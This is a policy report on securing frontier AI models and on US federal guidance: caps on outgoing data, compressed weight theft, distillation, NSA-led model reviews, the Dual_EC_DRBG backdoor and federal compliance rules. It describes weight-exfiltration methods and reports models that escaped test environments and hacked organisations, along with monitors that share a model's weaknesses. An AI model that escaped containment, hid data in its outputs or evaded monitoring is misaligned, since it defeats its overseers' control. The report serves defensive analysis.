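RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, though the technology was not ready for production in mid-2024. Gaps remained in March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's main processor to isolate their memory, and that vendors do not claim their commercial products can withstand physical attacks. An attacker might also combine several approved operations to extract data that none of them would reveal alone. Chip designs take years to change, so developers who want better protection in 2029 have to negotiate with manufacturers now.

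### Limits on outgoing data

A cap on outgoing data works even if every other safeguard has failed, because an intruder with full control of a server still has to get the files out. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending it takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second. At 1 megabit a second, it takes about 93 days, which gives defenders far longer to notice.

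Thieves can compress a model's files before copying them out. Companies also compress models, but they need the result to run quickly, while a thief can accept a copy that needs repair afterwards. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter, then retrained it on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of its original training data. Its accuracy on a standard knowledge test fell by only 1.6%. The table applies their results to the one-terabyte example.

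| Bits per parameter | Data to send | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (no further compression) | 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 93 days |
| 1.15 (tested on a small model) | 144 gigabytes | 3.2 hours | 13 days |
| 0.1 (suggested for a larger model) | 12.5 gigabytes | 17 minutes | 28 hours |

The last row is speculative. Brown and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter model could be compressed to 0.1 bits per parameter with little numerical error in the weights, but that does not prove the restored model would work well. When they compressed a 7-billion-parameter model to about 1.5 bits per parameter, with much less retraining, it scored 48.5% on a test where random guessing would score 25%. Nobody has published such a test on a frontier model. A defender should still plan for the second row, since the method will probably improve.

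The shorter time matters because it gives defenders fewer chances to notice the theft. If they have a 5% chance of noticing it on any day, a thief sending the uncompressed file at 1 megabit a second will finish unnoticed less than 1% of the time, compared with about half the time for the compressed file. To stretch the compressed theft to 93 days, defenders would have to lower the cap to about 0.14 megabits a second.

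Whether such a cap is practical depends on what the model is for. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. A connection of 1 megabit a second can serve 360,000 such users, which is plenty for a research laboratory. A service with a billion users would send 30 terabytes of text a day, as much data as 30 copies of the model. Splitting the service among many data centres lowers the traffic at each one but puts a copy of the weights in each. This may explain why RAND's experts disagreed sharply about the idea, with some calling it incredibly useful and others calling it both ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

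Two lines of research could make caps more practical. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) relies on text compressing much better than weights usually do. In its strictest design, the most capable model only answers short questions from a weaker "gateway" model outside the protected area, and the gateway writes the full reply. The other approach checks that outgoing text came from the model. A thief may hide pieces of the weights in replies that look ordinary, and a second system can look for replies that the model would not have produced. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining such checks with caps and a rule that every outgoing message must match an incoming request.

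None of these measures stops someone from physically carrying out a copy of the weights. A terabyte fits on a thumb-sized drive, so the higher security levels also require guards, device searches and escorts.

### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker can also copy what a model does without taking its weights. In distillation, the attacker sends the model many prompts and trains another model on its answers. A million answers of 1,000 words each come to about 6 gigabytes, which would pass through a 1-megabit-per-second connection in 13 hours. The connection is meant to carry answers, so neither a cap on outgoing data nor a check on where the answers came from will reveal anything wrong.

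Brown and colleagues note that a model distilled from another model's answers typically performs well below the original. Developers can limit how many answers each account receives, as RAND recommends at SL3, but attackers can open more accounts. Finding these attackers is a different job from securing servers and requires investigators who look for patterns across customers.

Unauthorised access can come from inside the supply chain. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an access key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider's tip in April 2026. Nobody took any weights, but people with that kind of access could have collected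 the models' answers for distillation.

### What the government has asked for

Two bills in Congress would have required the NSA to write an "AI security playbook". SC Media's *Bill to require development of federal AI security playbook* reported that the Senate version was expected to cover theft of weights and insider threats. According to Congress.wiki's summary, the House version would have required a public guide, classified detail, and reports to Congress after 90 and 270 days. It would also have required the NSA to consider when security needs might be so high that the government would have to be heavily involved.

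Congress enacted a looser requirement in December 2025, in section 6601 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) reproduces the text, which uses "guidance" instead of "playbook". The NSA's director must identify weaknesses in advanced AI that states could exploit for theft or sabotage, the parts of the supply chain that would help those states most, and strategies for defence. The section does not mention weights by name. It sets no deadline and allows the director to issue the guidance in classified form and decide who receives it.

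It is unclear whether the NSA has completed the guidance. A few developers might already have a classified version without the public knowing. Classifying details about foreign agencies' methods may be sensible, but a start-up or data-centre operator without cleared staff could not use classified guidance.

The Commerce Department had taken a more forceful approach in January 2025 with an export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule required a licence to export the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, unless those weights were published. It also set security conditions for foreign data centres that drew on FedRAMP High, a demanding set of SP 800-53 controls for cloud services. RAND lists FedRAMP High among its SL4 measures. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the department announced that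 it was rescinding it. As a result, nobody learned whether the security conditions were workable or would have kept weights safer.

### What developers say they meet

In May 2025, Anthropic put its ASL-3 protections into effect for models that might help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and preliminary limits on outgoing data. The controls mainly address sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. That same month, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer covers insiders who are either sophisticated or compromised by a state. The earlier wording had excluded only insiders who were both.

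*Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* disputes that the company meets even this standard, which still requires protection against organised criminals, corporate spies and ordinary employees. Anthropic reasonably withholds details that would help an attacker, so outsiders cannot check and the public has to rely on the company's word. A later section discusses a proposal for federal audits.

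Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends industry-wide security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for more dangerous models, but the company does not promise to reach that level by itself. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains the company's argument that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because a developer that acted alone might fall behind.

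Other companies may be in a similar position. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker gave a personal estimate that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 or approaching a solid SL3, and that the most advanced might be starting on SL4. The speaker acknowledged that no company had said so publicly. If the estimate is right, most developers could resist ordinary criminals but not a determined intelligence agency.

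### The cost to research

Strong isolation slows people down. Researchers in an SL5 enclave could not write and run code on the spot, and a company could not easily train one model across several sites, because it would have to move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives. RAND found that measures that would greatly hinder productivity and collaboration were the most controversial among its experts.

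In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) reported in May that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototype environments cut off from outside networks and run workloads in them to measure the lost productivity, but it gave no figures. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, though it had put little work into matching physical security. It had also built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights.

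A hypothetical example can illustrate the trade-off, even without published figures. If isolation made research 10% slower, a developer would lose about five weeks of progress a year. A theft could erase its whole lead at once and would also give the thief a model without safeguards. The five-week delay is reasonable for a company that is a year ahead and expects a serious theft attempt by a state. It is harder to justify for a company whose rivals are a month behind, or one that plans to publish its weights anyway. This comparison leaves out the harm a stolen model could do to everyone else, which the company has little commercial reason to consider because it does not bear that harm itself.

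This dilemma does not apply to restricted interfaces, temporary access, two-person approval and a cap on research clusters, which cost relatively little and help against criminals as well as states. The more expensive measures may come too late. Anthropic thinks AI could automate the work of top research teams as early as 2027, but its target for a broad hardening of its systems is July of that year, and the SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level sooner. Companies would probably need the government's help in any case, since they cannot grant security clearances or see classified intelligence about who is trying to steal from them.

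## Joint guidance and classified tests with the NSA and CISA

The NSA holds much of the government's classified intelligence about who breaks into American networks and how. CISA hears from the hospitals, utilities and civilian agencies that suffer the break-ins. NIST has neither source, but it has long experience turning technical knowledge into guidance that engineers can follow and assessors can check. The three agencies work together on public guidance. Since June 2026, the NSA and CISA have also had the classified task of measuring how well AI models can hack, on which NIST is only a consultant.

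### How the agencies came to write together

CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre led work on the first joint guidance on AI security, *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, in November 2023. The NSA and agencies from more than a dozen other countries also signed it. In April 2024 the NSA's AI Security Center led work on *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, for organisations that run a model somebody else built. Its advice includes keeping the model's weights in a separate, tightly restricted store. *AI Data Security*, published in May 2025, covers poisoned or altered data.

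NIST did not help write any of these, although the other agencies drew on its documents. The NSA and CISA usually publish such advice without the public drafts that slow NIST down, and they keep it short enough for a security team to use the week it comes out.

NIST joined the planning for AI incidents after CISA had already run two exercises with companies. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes how participants worked through imaginary attacks on AI systems to find out what information they would share and with whom. The second exercise also tested a draft playbook for cooperation between companies and government. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration then told NIST to work with industry on including AI in standards and response frameworks. Raunak and Cihon (2026) presented that task in *AI Incident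 Management* at a NIST workshop on 14 May. Raunak works in the Information Technology Laboratory and Cihon in CAISI, so both of NIST's AI units were involved.

### The Key Practices of October 2026

Five months later, NIST, NSA and CISA jointly published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but it may also suit companies that deploy such agents.

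| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get staff ready to respond |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; check and protect the monitors themselves |
| Respond | Collect, keep and analyse evidence; stop the unwanted activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before restarting the agent |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify the government; share information publicly |

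The technical measures mostly limit what an agent can reach and make it possible to stop the agent quickly. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the agencies issued them after a summer in which several companies' models escaped test environments and hacked real organisations. Johnson describes the document as the most detailed federal guidance yet on securing such environments.

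The agencies also advise companies to work with independent external auditors, and Johnson reports that they want senior executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project. Chris Painter, the president of the testing organisation METR, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests. That makes checking the monitors, one of the ten recommended practices, especially important, because an escape may go unnoticed if the monitor and the model share a weakness.

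In a control incident, unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, the AI system causes the problem. The agencies also define a near-miss, an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but did not. Companies should set criteria and severity scores for both. The aviation industry has long collected near-miss reports because near-misses are more common than crashes and often have the same causes.

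The NSA's announcement describes control incidents differently from the joint text, as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent" (NSA, 2026). In the joint text, an incident need not affect anyone outside the company, so an agent that breaks out of its test environment and then does nothing can still count. The NSA's wording would also cover a hijacked agent, which the joint text leaves out. Two companies with identical records could therefore report different numbers of incidents if their staff followed different definitions.

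The requests to report incidents matter most to outsiders, but voluntary guidance is weakest there. A developer that discloses an incident is embarrassed, while the victim and other companies get most of the benefit. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed.

The agencies ask companies to coordinate with affected parties and to open a channel for outsiders to report incidents, but they wrote the practices for whoever runs the agent. If an agent enters another firm's server, that firm sees an intrusion with no obvious source and may spend weeks looking for a criminal. The practices are voluntary, so they give the firm no right to the developer's logs or to compensation. A companion guide that explains how victims can recognise an agent's traces and find its operator would fill part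 of the gap without a new law.

### Executive Order 14409 step by step

The order of 2 June 2026 uses a different method. It creates a category, the "covered frontier model", and leaves officials to define it in secret by a model's ability to carry out cyber attacks. Rosen and O’Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, set out most of the procedure:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests of advanced cyber capabilities, and choose the threshold at which a model counts as covered. They consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and NIST.
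2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building would meet the threshold.
3. The NSA's director decides, after consulting several officials. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) lists CISA's director among them.
4. The developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it.
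5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The aim is to let operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, strengthen their defences before attackers can use the model.

Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) points out that the 30 days run before the release to trusted partners, not before the public launch. If a company planned to give partners a model on 1 March 2027 and the public on 1 April, the government's access could start on 30 January. Earlier drafts of the order allowed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

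Thirty days may be too short for a thorough test. Theo Bearman, one of the experts Rosen and O'Brien quote, notes that outside evaluators already struggle to reach firm conclusions in the time developers give them. Bearman also objects that the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so it could miss a model that is dangerous in biology but poor at hacking. O'Brien wants the NSA to consider models that companies keep for their own use, since developers often run their most capable systems internally long before release.

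Participation is voluntary. The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argues that the order could not lawfully have created one anyway, because it invokes no statute that would allow such a requirement.

NIST has a small role. Officials must consult it on the benchmark, and the Congressional Research Service also lists it among the agencies involved in the voluntary framework, which sets the terms on which developers hand over their models. NIST cannot veto the threshold or vote on which models meet it. Its existing agreements with developers continue separately.

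The NSA's role grew again on 5 June, when Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum directs the NSA, through its AI Security Center, to work with the Defense and Energy Departments and the Director of National Intelligence to help industry secure data centres and advanced AI. The help could include joint testing and technical support, which developers facing foreign intelligence agencies can't easily buy elsewhere.

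The Congressional Research Service warns that the arrangement creates a security risk because federal systems will hold sensitive details of many companies' models in one place, making those systems a target. Latham & Watkins expects the limits on government access to weights to influence whether many developers take part. Keeping a second copy of the weights in a government building adds much more to the risk of theft than sending prompts to a model on the developer's servers, which adds little.

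### The framework since August

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by the deadline, but would not disclose its contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmarking process and the threshold, but not the framework. An official told Axios that the White House did not have to "broadcast" the framework just because it was unclassified.

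Officials went through the framework with leading AI companies the next day, and the companies agreed to it. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the White House had no plan to publish it. What outsiders know comes mainly from people familiar with the discussions. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, gives the fullest account:

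- The framework applies to closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security. A person familiar with the briefing said that neither condition had a clear definition.
- Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and officials from several agencies will review it.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the developer's own employees have only limited use of it.
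- Models with published weights appear to be outside the framework.

The limit on employees' access would go further than anything in the order's public text, because it could restrict how a company uses its own unreleased model. The apparent exclusion of open models makes practical sense because the government cannot control who uses a model after anyone can download it. But a review before publication would be the last chance to find a problem. Nolan observes that the exclusion also leaves out the Chinese open models that worry Washington most. Their developers would have been unlikely to volunteer, however.

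Smaller American companies object for a different reason: they fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview and that a coalition from the left and the right wants the text published. The White House had not released the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), or by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers as still unknown. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many models have gone through a review, or whether a review has changed any of them.

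Critics also dispute whether the scheme is voluntary in practice. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and waited until July for approval of a broad release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which Conner also wrote, treats these events as the start of unofficial licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion on 26 June, so the criticism comes from more than one political side.

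The critics have a good case. The order's ban on licensing only restricts how officials may read one section of that order, and does not limit export controls or any other power. Anthropic's Fable models are publicly available again, but a company that saw them withdrawn has a reason to accept the next "request". This does not show that the intervention was wrong, and even the Center for American Progress allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of judicial review.

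The companies made a more public promise on 29 September, when the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed an accord with Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: controls inside each company, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to oversee the rest. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty. Its auditors would examine how companies control their models but would not check the government's benchmark.

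### Open drafts and classified thresholds

NIST and the NSA are thus producing two kinds of standard for the same few companies.

| | NIST's open drafts | The classified threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | NIST staff, often with outside co-authors | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, after consulting NIST and others |
| Who can object beforehand | Anyone who reads the draft | Officials, and developers with whom they choose to share it |
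| What outsiders can check | The text, and often the comments and NIST's reasons | Almost nothing |
| Time taken | No public draft of the AI overlays after nearly 16 months | 60 days allowed by the order |
| Likely failure | It arrives after developers have moved on | A mistake goes unnoticed |

Secrecy has several advantages for a hacking test. It keeps the answers away from the models, which CAISI could not do with public challenges. Some tasks might involve unrepaired flaws that publication would reveal. A list of the skills that worry the NSA would also help foreign agencies work out which of their methods the NSA can detect. A company that knew the exact threshold could tune a model to score just below it.

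Most of these reasons apply to the tasks, some to the threshold and few to the procedure. In the TrojAI programme, NIST kept its test models secret but published how it built them, how it scored the detectors and what had gone wrong in the tests. The NSA could likewise disclose how many times it runs each test, how a developer can challenge a result and how many models it designates in a year, without revealing the tasks.

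The number of runs matters because a threshold turns a noisy measurement into a yes or a no. Suppose the benchmark had 50 tasks and a model had to solve 30 of them to count as covered. A model with a 55% chance on each task would solve 27 or 28 on average, but it would solve 30 or more by chance in over a quarter of the runs. The testers' skill adds more uncertainty, as it did in CAISI's hijacking tests, because a model may show more hacking ability when a tester gives it better tools.

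State laws avoid this problem with a cruder rule. Latham & Watkins note that California and New York define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer can calculate its model's total before training starts, but that total reveals little about whether the model can hack into a bank, which is what the classified benchmark tries to measure. Under the classified benchmark, however, a developer may not know whether its model is covered until the government tells it.

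### The Dual_EC_DRBG case

NIST has relied on the NSA's private expertise before, with bad results. In 2006, NIST published SP 800-90, a guideline with four methods of generating random numbers. Computers use such numbers to make encryption keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can read the encrypted messages. The NSA had championed one of the four methods, Dual_EC_DRBG, and supplied its constants.

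The constants, P and Q, are points on an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get another. To multiply a point by a whole number, a computer adds the point to itself that many times, using shortcuts. This is quick, but working backwards from the result to the number is practically impossible. The possible back door works like this:

1. The generator holds a secret number, s. It calculates the point sQ, takes the point's first coordinate, drops 16 bits and releases the rest as random output.
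2. It then calculates sP and uses the first coordinate of that point as its next secret.
3. Suppose that whoever chose the constants picked them so that P = dQ, and kept the number d. That person sees one block of output and tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits. One of them gives the point sQ, and later output shows which.
4. Multiplying that point by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP. Its first coordinate is the generator's next secret, so the holder of d can predict everything that follows.

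Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft presented this possibility at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They did not say that the NSA had kept such a number, and nobody could prove it from the constants. NIST's document included instructions for generating new constants, but products that needed federal certification had to use the originals. NIST left the method in place for another six years.

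In September 2013 *The New York Times* reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had engineered the weakness. NIST advised against the method within days and dropped it from a revised draft in April 2014. The NSA's research director later wrote that the agency should have stopped supporting the method as soon as researchers found the possible trapdoor, but did not admit that the NSA had one. Others may have exploited the same design. In 2015 Juniper Networks disclosed unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers found that intruders had replaced Q with a constant of their own.

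NIST's advisory committee asked outside experts to review what had gone wrong. The committee's July 2014 report recommended that NIST employ more cryptographers of its own and be able to assess the NSA's advice, rejecting it when necessary. In 2016 NIST adopted written principles for its cryptographic work, including transparency, openness and technical merit. The law still requires NIST to consult the NSA.

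The main test of these reforms has been the competition to replace today's encryption with methods that quantum computers cannot break. NIST invited proposals in 2016, published the candidates and let anyone attack them. In 2022, two researchers in Belgium broke one of the remaining candidates, SIKE, on an ordinary computer in about an hour. NIST approved the first three standards in August 2024. The process took almost eight years, but it exposed SIKE's weakness before any agency had to depend on it.

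Public comments protect people only if the agency that receives them has the expertise and independence to act on them. NIST published Dual_EC_DRBG in full, and outsiders warned about it early, but the warning had little effect because NIST trusted the NSA more than the critics. NIST has even less independence under Executive Order 14409, because the NSA can turn down NIST's advice.

Publication did, however, let two people at Microsoft find the problem in the random-number generator without anyone's permission. Only a small group can check the classified benchmark in the same way. A bad random-number generator weakens every product that contains it, whereas a bad threshold in the benchmark would lead to wrong judgments about particular models. Companies may face needless delay if the threshold is too low, and a dangerous model may reach partners and then the public without a government review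 if it is too high.

The NSA still has its old conflict of interest, because it protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, often when both run the same software. A model that finds unknown flaws is useful for either job, and early access lets the agency use it before most defenders can. The order sets up a clearinghouse under the Treasury, with the NSA and CISA, to coordinate the repair of flaws. But the framework is unpublished, so the public cannot know what officials must do with a flaw they discover during those 30 days.

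### Who should check the NSA's judgement?

Mingyan Liu proposes an outside check in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch errors. This slightly overstates the director's formal power, since the Treasury and CISA help set the threshold. But in practice the NSA probably knows far more about advanced hacking than the Treasury does, and its director alone makes the final decision.

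Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These are nonprofit or university-run institutions that work for the government under long-term contracts, and they already have secure buildings and cleared staff. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which helped run TrojAI. Because their contracts restrict outside work, they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and the tasks could stay secret.

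The proposal deals better with pressure from companies than with pressure from the NSA. The centres depend on government sponsors, and the NSA is part of the Defense Department. One of Liu's candidates, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, has worked mainly for the NSA for decades. An assessor would be more independent if a different department chose and paid it, or if it could report disagreements to the congressional intelligence committees, whose members can read classified material. Assessment would also take up some of the 30 days, unless the centres concentrated on checking the benchmark between reviews. That work would suit them better, because a benchmark error affects every model, not just the one under review.

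Liu's other remedy is easier to adopt. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. The Center for American Progress points out that an administration could now, in theory, give early access to one political party's national committee and refuse it to the other's without anyone else knowing. Publishing the criteria would not reveal test questions or how the NSA breaks into computers. NIST could circulate a draft for comment by the rural hospitals and small utilities that the order is supposed to help, and keep the list of approved partners secret if officials thought publishing it would attract attackers.

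## How guidance becomes binding on federal agencies

Private developers can decline almost everything that NIST, the NSA and CISA have asked of them so far, but civilian federal agencies have less choice because Congress has made part of NIST's work compulsory for the government's own computers. The main statute is the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), and the main overseer is the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that controls agencies' budgets.

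### Where "should" becomes "must"

Title 15 of the U.S. Code requires NIST to develop security standards and guidelines, including minimum requirements, for systems that agencies or their contractors operate, other than national security systems. Title 40 directs the Secretary of Commerce to issue standards based on NIST's work. For most of these standards, the Secretary can decide whether to make them mandatory, but those that set minimum security requirements "shall be compulsory and binding". In 2002 Congress passed two versions of this provision within a month, one giving the job to the Office of Management and Budget and the other to Commerce, and it didn't settle on Commerce until 2022.

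FISMA, in title 44 of the U.S. Code, makes the head of each agency responsible for its compliance. The table shows how these laws connect to NIST's documents.

| Text | Issued by | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Title 15 | Congress | NIST must write standards and minimum requirements |
| Title 40 | Congress | The Commerce Secretary must make the minimum requirements compulsory |
| FIPS 199 (2004) | Commerce Department | Agencies must rate the harm that a failure of each system could do |
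| FIPS 200 (2006) | Commerce Department | Agencies must meet minimum requirements in 17 areas, using controls from SP 800-53 |
| FISMA | Congress | Agency heads must comply with these standards and with OMB's policies |
| Circular A-130 (revised 2016) | OMB | Agencies must follow NIST's Special Publications as well as its standards |

SP 800-53 is a guideline, but FIPS 200 makes it mandatory for federal agencies. FIPS 200 refers to SP 800-53 as amended, so NIST can change the catalogue of controls without new approval from the Secretary of Commerce. In August 2025, NIST added controls on software updates less than three months after an executive order called for them. OMB Circular A-130 requires agencies to follow NIST's other Special Publications. Agencies normally have a year to apply new guidance to existing systems, but new systems must comply as soon as they are deployed.

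Before 2002, the Secretary of Commerce could waive a standard that would harm an agency's mission or cost too much. The current provision has no waiver. Agencies instead get flexibility by tailoring the controls and through the official who decides whether each system may run.

### Authorising a purchased language model

Suppose a pensions agency buys access to a commercial language model that will summarise claimants' letters and draft replies for staff to check. NIST's Risk Management Framework, in SP 800-37, sets out the procedure. After some preparation, the agency goes through six steps:

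1. **Categorise.** FIPS 199 defines a low impact as limited harm, a moderate impact as serious harm and a high impact as severe or catastrophic harm. The letters contain medical and bank details, so the agency rates confidentiality moderate. A false summary could cost someone a pension, which makes integrity moderate too. Availability is low because staff can read the letters themselves. The system as a whole is therefore moderate.
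2. **Select controls.** The moderate baseline has 287 controls and enhancements. Security staff decide which ones the supplier will handle, which the agency will handle and which they will share. The baseline omits penetration testing (CA-8), so the agency has to add it if it wants anyone to try to hijack the model.
3. **Implement.** Engineers connect the service to the agency's sign-in system, restrict which files the model can read and turn on logging. They describe each control in a security plan.
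4. **Assess.** Assessors check the controls against the plan. The agency lists any failures in a second document, with a date for fixing each one.
5. **Authorise.** A senior official reads the results and decides whether to accept the remaining risk on the agency's behalf. If so, the official signs an authorisation to operate, sometimes with conditions.
6. **Monitor.** The agency keeps checking the controls and reassesses the system after significant changes.

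The fifth step makes the requirement less strict in practice. The agency must choose controls, test them and obtain an official's signature, but the official may sign while some controls are still failing. This is sensible when a fault is minor and the service is urgent, but it also means that an authorised system can have a serious known weakness.

Monitoring is harder for a language model than for most software. A supplier can replace the model and keep the product's name, leaving the agency with test results for a model it no longer uses. SP 800-53 calls for agencies to analyze the effects of changes, but an agency can do this only if it knows about them. It therefore needs a contract term that requires notice, and time to repeat its tests before the new model is put into use.

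### FedRAMP and AI services

Most agencies will buy a large model as a cloud service, which makes it subject to the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, runs the program. An assessor examines a cloud service once against controls from SP 800-53, and agencies can reuse the results. A December 2022 law requires agencies to presume that the assessment is adequate.

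The pensions agency's official still has to sign a separate authorisation. FedRAMP can establish that the supplier encrypts stored letters, but not that the agency has limited who may upload them.

In August 2025 the General Services Administration announced that FedRAMP would prioritise AI services, particularly chat assistants that federal staff would use routinely. Suppliers had to offer features such as single sign-on and keep agencies' data separate. They could use FedRAMP 20x, a faster route that replaces much of the written documentation with automated checks. Agencies can also use many models through Microsoft, Amazon and Google cloud services, which were already authorised.

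The announcement gave AI services priority for FedRAMP review but added no tests for backdoors or hijacking. FedRAMP's standard moderate baseline includes penetration testing, but a tester could attack the supplier's servers thoroughly without checking whether an instruction hidden in a claimant's letter can hijack the model. An agency that relies on the FedRAMP assessment alone may therefore know very little about the model's security.

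### OMB's memoranda on AI

OMB can add duties without waiting for a new standard. The list of memoranda that the White House publishes includes three on agencies' use of AI:

- **M-25-21** (April 2025) gave agencies a year to apply minimum practices to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. These include testing before use, continued monitoring and human oversight. Agencies can grant themselves waivers.
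- **M-25-22** (April 2025) covers purchasing. It tells agencies to stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent, and to seek notice before a supplier adds new AI features.
- **M-26-04** (December 2025) requires agencies to buy language models that follow the administration's "unbiased AI principles", which are truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

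The pensions agency would probably have to apply the M-25-21 practices if staff relied on the summaries to decide claims. Testing under that memorandum could include security, but it mainly checks whether the system works properly and treats people fairly.

OMB issued M-26-04 less than five months after the executive order that called for it, so OMB can impose requirements on language models quickly when the president wants them. Through June 2026, no title on the list concerned protecting AI models against attack.

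### What a finished AI overlay would change

NIST's AI overlays will be Interagency Reports, which Circular A-130 makes mandatory only when OMB says so. FIPS 200 makes SP 800-53 binding, but not every document that adapts it. An agency's legal duties will therefore not change just because NIST finishes an overlay.

The practical effects would come sooner. The pensions agency's staff would have a ready-made list of controls for a language model, and the assessor could ask why they had left out a particular control. FedRAMP could use the same list to design an AI baseline, which would affect suppliers that want to sell to many agencies.

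OMB could make the overlay binding by requiring it in a memorandum, with a deadline and perhaps an exception for low-risk uses. NIST could also make the most important controls binding by moving them into the baselines that agencies already have to use for ordinary systems. A memorandum would suit AI better, because the baselines also cover systems such as payroll databases, which don't need protection against prompt injection. Under either approach, agencies would not have to follow the discussion beneath each control, which contains most of the AI advice.

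### The software attestation rule and its withdrawal

A requirement that depends on an OMB memorandum is also easy to withdraw, as happened with the requirement based on NIST's secure software guidance. President Biden ordered new software rules in May 2021, after Russian spies hid malicious code in SolarWinds software updates. NIST responded with SP 800-218, a framework of practices for developing software securely.

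| Date | What happened | Effect on suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Biden signs Executive Order 14028 | None yet |
| February 2022 | NIST publishes SP 800-218 | They may follow it |
| September 2022 | OMB issues M-22-18 | Agencies must collect signed statements that suppliers follow certain practices |
| June 2023 | OMB issues M-23-16 | They get more time |
| March 2024 | CISA releases a common form | Deadlines follow in June for critical software and September for the rest |
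| January 2025 | Biden orders changes to the procurement rules | CISA would check the statements |
| June 2025 | President Trump cancels that plan | They still have to sign the form |
| January 2026 | OMB issues M-26-05 | Each agency decides what to ask for |

The form, called an attestation, required an executive to confirm that the company protected the computers it used to build software, tracked where its code came from, and looked for flaws. A company that could not sign had to explain how it would fix the problem or provide an independent assessment.

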